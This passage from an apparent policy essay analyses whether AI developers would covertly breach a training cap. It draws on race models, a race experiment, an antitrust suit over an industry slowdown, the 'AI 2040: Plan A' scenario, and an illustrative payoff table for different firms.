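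Whether the firms race depends on how likely a disaster is. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing by both firms is not stable, because each would do better to slow down and protect its own profits. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and expectations can decide which one happens. Evidence that a rival is obeying the cap would be most useful in this middle range. When the risk is low, a firm would race even if it knew its rival was willing to hold back.

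Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their newest capabilities for some time. A firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn who is ahead but can't respond to what a rival does next, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival by racing again. A regulator could partly avoid the problem by publishing whether each developer obeyed the cap, without publishing how capable its models are.

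Gan tries to measure how much a common rule would achieve by modeling three developers as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the developers race. If a rule limits research equally for all three, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

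These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and then set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at that speed. With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, competition for the commercial prize explains less of the difference between racing and coordination. A more robust result is that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Developers therefore have a reason to want a cap, but each also has a reason to care whether the others obey it.

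Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. This would remove much of the reason to race, but it might not stop a developer from cheating, because one that trained in secret could use the others' findings without sharing its own.

### Unsafe choices in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants raced against each other in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a higher immediate payoff but increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending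 on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the other player's previous choice, with participants more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

This supports the premise that a developer responds to cheating by rivals, though the researchers found the pattern only after their original predictions failed. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely in some circumstances, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players could see each other's choices, whereas a developer would usually have to guess whether a rival was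 breaking the cap.

A developer that suspects a rival of training covertly can report it instead of breaking the rules too, and under an enforced cap it would gain if the regulator punished the rival. This is the best objection to the premise, but it depends on the regulator acting on reports. The EPA failed to do so for years after Mercedes-Benz reported a competitor's engine. Inspectors would need to investigate reports quickly and publish the results. Developers should not choose or pay their own inspectors, since pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully under a system that ended this arrangement and checked their work.

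### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Developers could try to reassure one another directly, but they may get sued for it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

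The plaintiffs say the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent subscribers across the country.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley had said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

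The suit may fail, because public statements of support on the same day are not obviously an agreement, and the companies might have been responding to the same evidence of danger. A developer may lose customers if it slows down alone, but even a weak lawsuit makes private talks about restraint riskier, because developers that slow down together may have to defend themselves in court.

A cap passed by the legislature would avoid much of this problem, because a company that obeys a law does not need an agreement with its competitors. The plaintiffs themselves accept that the companies are allowed to ask for regulation or for an exemption. Developers might still hesitate to show one another how they use their compute. A law could instead have them report to an agency, which would then announce which of them had complied.

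### Whether the decision-makers need a justification

Developers have already made most of the argument that someone more dangerous will build powerful AI if they don't. Governments could accept the same reasoning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is conjecture about officials, but an executive who feared the same rival could reach the same conclusion.

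A justification for covert training would be most useful to a chief executive who has to persuade other people to work on it. Many engineers would presumably refuse to break the law for a larger bonus, but some might do it to keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands. The justification could therefore affect whether anyone agrees to take part more than whether the executive wants the run.

However, the managers at Volkswagen seem to have broken the rules without any noble reason, so taking away a developer's justification might not stop it from training in secret. Governments could still weaken the justification by bringing foreign developers under the same cap and showing that those developers obey it.

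### Why a secret run might not stay secret

The decision depends on whether executives expect the run to stay secret, not on whether it will. Volkswagen kept its software secret for almost nine years although many employees knew about it, and groups of managers tend to be optimistic about risk. A developer could therefore go ahead with a run that outsiders would expect to be discovered.

Staff are probably the greatest threat to secrecy. Suppose 100 people know enough to report a run, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within the year is 63 percent. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because colleagues share loyalties and watch what others do. The Volkswagen engineers who objected apparently told only their superiors. But many AI researchers fear the technology itself, whereas the Volkswagen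 engineers had no comparable reason to fear for their own lives. Some of the employees who signed the open letter about slowing AI development would presumably object to a secret run.

A developer that sells shares while hiding a serious breach of the law may also be deceiving its shareholders as well as the regulator, so its executives could face securities-fraud charges on top of any penalty for the run. However, Dyck and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of corporate frauds normally stay hidden. If that is right, investors are a useful addition to inspection but a poor substitute for it.

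Governments could reward and protect people who report violations. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project includes whistleblower protection among the steps that governments could take soon. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, which would not depend on anyone inside the company coming forward. Such measures can deter a developer only if it knows about them in advance, although a secret monitoring programme may still catch one that cheats.

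### The debate over "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The paper recommends this plan and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. It led to a long discussion of covert AI projects, mostly about states, but parts of it also apply to companies.

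Under the plan, the two countries find all existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and raise a shared limit on capabilities over time. Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

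The project's figures are uncertain. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that a skilled Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, so the authors think there is a one in five chance that the true figure is outside it. They also say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

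A company would probably be worse at hiding training than the Chinese state. Its own government can search its offices and question its staff, and the company can't order the police to protect a secret. But the estimate assumes a strict inspection system that both countries have worked hard to build. A company under a national cap with few inspectors might find it easier to cheat than China would under Plan A.

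A hidden project's small share of compute is also a weaker objection under some caps than under others. Under Plan A, lawful projects keep improving and have almost all the chips, so a small hidden project falls further behind every year. If a cap holds lawful projects at a fixed level, the hidden project doesn't have to keep up with their progress. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one defender of the plan conceded that a project with 100,000 chips might gain a real advantage if governments had dismantled the rest of the chip supply, though it would gain little under Plan A. A fixed cap therefore needs stricter inspection the longer it lasts.

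### Whether fear of AI would stop a cheat

Another participant in that discussion doubted that either government would want a covert project, because if both were frightened enough to sign such a deal, they would also be too frightened to break it. The participant also thought that spies would be more than 70 percent likely to discover a covert project if governments had dismantled the chip supply.

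Someone else replied that fear affects where the two sides set the limit but not whether they are tempted to exceed it. Suppose both sides think the safest sensible limit is 100. Each might still prefer 110 while the other stays at 100, because it would get all the extra power and bear only part of the extra danger. If they become more afraid and lower the limit to 50, each may want to be at 55.

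The reply is convincing about small breaches, but less so about large ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and a moratorium for two countries, and assumes that racing has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the advantage of winning. In the simplest case, a catastrophe is worth 0 and racing turns a certain safe loss into a certain win. Racing then gives the country 0.85 instead of 1 − *W*, so it is the better choice only if *W* is above 0.15. A country that would gain little from winning therefore has a selfish reason not to race.

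Fear of an AI catastrophe also deters a developer less when a rival is already cheating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a catastrophe would harm the loser of the race as well as the winner. A developer that thinks its rival will build a dangerous system anyway can't protect itself by staying out of the race, but if it thinks the rival is obeying the cap, its own secret run would be the main source of danger. So fear can help to enforce a cap, but mainly when developers already trust one another to obey it.

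### A leader, a laggard and a favoured firm

The five premises apply differently to different developers. The following amounts are again invented, in billions of dollars, and the worst punishment is the loss of a licence:

| | Market leader | Failing laggard | Firm with government backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the run | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Most it can lose | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| Chance of punishment | 10% | 10% | 2% |
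| Expected loss | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| Does cheating pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

The market leader has the most to lose and the least need to cheat. It also has many employees, investors and competitors who might expose it. Its position is less safe than it looks if a rival is close behind, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, or if investors expect it to keep growing as fast as before. In this example, the leader would cheat if the gain were $50 billion instead of $30 billion. Proof that its closest rivals are obeying the cap may do more to keep the leader compliant than a larger penalty would.

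A failing laggard has little to lose, because it may go bankrupt anyway. The threat of losing its licence would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 50 percent. But a laggard may lack the chips and money for a large run, and the cap gives it a lawful way to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms hold back, the leader may pause while the follower catches up. A real laggard could also catch up lawfully, as far as the cap. It is dangerous mainly if it still controls a lot of compute but will run out of money before it catches up. Prison for its managers would deter it better than a fine, and a regulator could watch companies in financial trouble more closely.

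Losing its licence would hurt the firm with government backing as much as it would hurt the leader, but the firm doesn't expect to lose it. Raising the penalty would do little, because officials may not impose it. If some officials know about the run and approve of it, the developer is hiding it only from the regulator, the courts or other countries. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and other countries would check the results, which would make it harder for a government to protect a favoured company. A national cap has no such outside check unless the law lets independent inspectors and courts act against the government's wishes.
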